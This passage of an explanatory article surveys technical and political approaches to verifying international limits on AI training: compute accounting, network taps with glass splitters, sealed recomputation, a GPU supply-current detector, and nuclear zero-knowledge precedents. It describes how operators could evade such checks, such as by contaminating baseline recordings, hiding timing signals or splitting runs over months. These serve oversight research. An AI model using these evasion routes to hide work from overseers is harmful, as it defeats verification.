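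Recomputation also checks only the work the operator declares. Scher and Thiergart suggested "compute accounting" to look for undeclared work on known chips. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm 6.9 million, 0.3 million are unexplained. A banned training run that needed 5 million chip-hours would not fit into one such month, but it could be spread over 17, so the verifier would have to keep a running total.

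None of this helps if a government has a data centre that nobody else knows about. Scher considers this the hardest problem in the field.

### Equipment that neither side trusts

The operator could build a network tap that sends false hashes, and the verifier could build one that steals data. Chips are so complex that neither side could be sure the other had not hidden something in them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a design in which no processor has to be trusted by both sides.

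In Cankaya's version, the verifier supplies the tap. The tap's output passes through a splitter, a piece of fused glass fibre that sends the same light down two paths. The operator receives one copy, calculates the hashes from its own data, and checks that the tap has sent nothing else. The tap might still hide a message in the timing of the signal, so the operator's equipment resends the signal with different timing. A second splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which confirms that the operator has not changed the hashes. Both sides can inspect the splitters with a microscope.

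The sealed computers follow the same principle. Cankaya recommends at least three sets, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, which release a verdict only if they all agree. The machine that repeats a calculation does not receive the operator's claimed result, so it cannot copy it. Similarly, chemists in the OPCW's designated laboratories analyse samples without knowing which one is real.

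Cankaya and colleagues expect developing a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya hopes a full system will cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. These are the designers' own estimates for equipment that nobody has yet deployed.

The design also suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can run a model behind one tapped connection that carries mostly text. In a training run, far more chips exchange far more data, so the verifier would need either a much larger sealed area or much faster taps. The system also needs guards, cameras and regular inspections to keep anyone from bypassing the taps.

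### Measuring a chip's electric current

A simpler sensor can help reveal undeclared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He then used recordings of permitted work, with no examples of training, to build a detector that raised an alarm whenever the current stopped resembling those recordings.

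The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training he had disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training he hid among permitted work on the test day, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Earlier researchers had used examples to teach detectors to recognise AI training. Kimpson reports that these detectors were right 97 or 98 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, but one caught only 43 per cent of the training disguised by a method that was not in its examples. A detector that looks for anything unfamiliar avoids this problem because it does not need examples of the disguise.

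Kimpson used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. He did not test the detector against an operator who had studied it and adapted. The experiment produced one false alarm, which is too few to give a reliable rate. But at the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips, each with its own sensor, would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier could ignore most of them by responding only when many sensors raise the alarm together, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once.

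The recording of permitted work is the weak point. If inspectors accidentally leave out a type of permitted work, they notice the mistake because the detector raises alarms almost continuously. But if the operator secretly contaminates the recording, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson suggests testing the detector with work that the verifier knows to be training, but this did not expose every kind of contamination. The verifier therefore has to control the conditions in which it makes the recording, which requires time inside the operator's data centre.

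### Assurance against secrecy

Access of this kind has often been the main obstacle to arms control. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley summarises, argue that agreements are rare because the access that shows a state is complying can also reveal weaknesses that its rival could exploit in a war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they cannot agree, even if both would prefer to limit the weapon.

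Daley writes that Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain much of the difference between weapons by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use and how closely the two are mixed. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian purpose, so observers can count them in satellite images. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector checking which it produces may also learn a company's trade secrets.

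Daley places AI between these cases. A large data centre is as easy to spot as a missile base, but the same chips may serve a hospital, a company and an intelligence agency. An inspector who measured how heavily the chips were used could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which data centres its military relies on.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to reduce this conflict for nuclear warheads. Inspectors may need to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead, but its design is secret. The three adapted the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

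In their test, the host country sends neutrons through the object towards detectors that count them. The count would reveal something about the design, so the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to bring a real warhead up to an agreed total. Suppose that total is 5,000 and a real warhead produces 4,000 counts at one detector, so the host preloads 1,000. The inspector reads about 5,000, which she already expected, and does not learn that the warhead produced 4,000. If a fake produces only 3,600, the detector reads about 4,600. Random variation in a count of 5,000 is about 71 (its square root), so a shortfall of 400 is far too large to be chance.

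A dishonest host could preload 1,400 in the detectors meant for the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the object and which to use on a warhead that both sides accept as real. If she uses each set on the item the host intended for the other, the detectors read 4,600 for the fake and 5,400 for the real warhead. The host therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being caught in each test, and about a 3 per cent chance of passing five tests undetected.

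Several parts of this method carry over to AI. In Cankaya's system, the operator must also fix its records before the verifier makes a random choice, and the verifier learns little more than whether the records match. Glaser and his colleagues wanted detectors without electronics for the same reason Cankaya uses glass splitters. Cankaya notes that nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic equipment that rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

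Inspectors can compare all warheads of one type with a single accepted example because they are nearly identical. This method works less well for AI because every training run is different, and the verifier can compare a run only with the operator's own declaration. A match shows that the declaration is true, but not that the model is safe. Another difference is that dismantling a warhead removes it for good, whereas anyone with access to a model can copy it.

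Cryptographers can already write zero-knowledge proofs for ordinary calculations, and these could in principle replace the sealed computers. Cankaya keeps the proofs as an alternative until they are mature enough for AI workloads.

### The state of the field

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own:

- security features inside the AI chips
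- network taps
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expected that operators could get around the first three until researchers made substantial progress. Their working paper had not been peer reviewed.

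Scher's 2026 catalogue addresses a harder problem, verifying a ban on some kinds of AI research. He starts from a draft agreement, which he helped write, to halt the development of superintelligence. He sorts 28 verification mechanisms into four groups.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations that could do banned research | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code |
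| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, limits on which models can run |
| The spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Better protection of model weights |

Five of the 28 methods, including all three in the last row, make violations less likely but do not provide evidence about compliance, so they are not verification in the usual sense. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at finding secret projects, while automated checks would suit declared organisations because such checks can protect privacy. He also warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression, which is easy to imagine with sting operations and employee-monitoring software.

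Engineers have begun to build parts of such a system. Amodo is working on a pilot of recomputation with network taps on a rack of H200 chips, and hosts the chip that Kimpson used. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed with H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat its checks, has authority over the test plan, and publishes the results, including failures.

These descriptions of the testbeds come from Amodo's own article, which also presents Lucid's work, so they show what the two companies are attempting but not how well it works. Lucid's arrangement is more reassuring because it uses an outside team, and a company has little reason to look hard for faults in its own product. The results will mean more once that team reports which checks it could defeat.

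Some of the money comes from philanthropy. Longview's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, open until June 2025, offered support for attempts to break security hardware, for workshops, and for a new research organisation. Baker and colleagues name government AI institutes and DARPA as other possible funders. DARPA ran Project Vela under an earlier name.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the two countries that matter most for AI agreements. It distinguishes approaches based on oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure, describes some as more mature than others, and calls for research that both countries can trust.

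### Is this another Project Vela?

Amodo names Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as models for its field. It argues that verification technology made "extraordinary international coordination" on nuclear weapons possible. That is partly true. Vela made seismologists much better at recognising underground tests, but governments took until 1996 to agree on a comprehensive ban.

AI researchers can run their own experiments to check their methods, while the seismologists of 1960 had to wait for a nuclear explosion to check theirs. Kimpson, for example, ran 62 labelled experiments on one chip. But a new type of chip or training method could make a detector out of date within a few years, whereas what seismologists learned stayed useful because underground explosions produced the same kinds of waves in 1990 as in 1960.

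Daley doubts that better monitoring necessarily makes agreement easier. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Software that detects undeclared runs could also infer secrets from the monitoring data, such as the pace of a laboratory's experiments. The inspected country would then provide less data, and the other side would become less certain and demand more access. Opponents of the agreement in both countries could use the remaining doubt to raise the standard of proof.

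A simple example shows how better software could prevent an agreement. Suppose the verifier insists on an 80 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the operator will accept losing up to ten secrets. With the old software, the data gives an 80 per cent chance and reveals eight secrets, so they can agree. New software raises the chance to 95 per cent but extracts 15 secrets from the same data, so the operator withholds a third of the data. If that cuts the loss to ten secrets but lowers the chance of detection to 75 per cent, they can no longer agree.

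The agreement would survive with different numbers, so Daley has identified a danger rather than a general rule. The outcome depends on whether an improvement increases detection faster than it exposes secrets. A satellite that captures more of everything may do both. A system that releases only hashes and verdicts should strike a much better balance, although the number of hashes would still give some indication of how busy a data centre is.

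Daley therefore wants equipment that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country check what the verifier collected and kept. He thinks nobody has shown that this can be done against a hostile state. On balance, his argument supports research like Cankaya's, but it also means that researchers should measure what a system leaks as carefully as what it detects. Vela's managers had less reason to measure leaks, because distant seismometers revealed little about a country except where its explosions and earthquakes were.

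Politics may also limit what better technology can achieve. Miars and colleagues scored the verification of 31 arms control agreements out of 100. START I, an American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, with almost 59. The Biological Weapons Convention scored about 19, although it also covers weapons of mass destruction. The scores depend on the choice of weights, but the gap between these two treaties is large. Miars and colleagues attribute the high scores to the equal incentives and abilities of the two superpowers, and expect deep access to AI systems to be harder to justify. The Straits Times quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that China is probably "many years behind" in chips. If American leaders believe that, they have less reason to accept inspectors in return for access to Chinese data centres. Daley makes a similar point about any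 country that expects a small lead to become permanent.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can also show what will not work. Vela, for example, is a good precedent for funding research before a treaty exists, but it gives little reason to expect that the research will produce one.

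Speed is the greatest difference. The Group of Scientific Experts had two decades to develop the monitoring network for the test ban. Daley argues that developing verification for AI cannot take that long and recommends short rounds of testing, which each country could begin separately or through unofficial contacts. Similarly, Cankaya prefers existing chips and off-the-shelf parts so that governments can install the equipment within weeks or months.

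The checks must also be fast. Cankaya's verifier can ask for old records at any time, which may deter cheating but might not reveal a banned model until someone has trained and copied it. Daley objects that this would give governments information but no warning. A current sensor like Kimpson's could raise an alarm within seconds, and recomputation could then establish what the chips had been doing.

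Automation may make the methods that are ready now less useful. Whistleblowers and interviews work because a secret project needs skilled workers, and Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. He expects AI systems to do much more of the research within several years. A government with enough hidden chips would then need few human experts, leaving fewer people to interview or to report the project.
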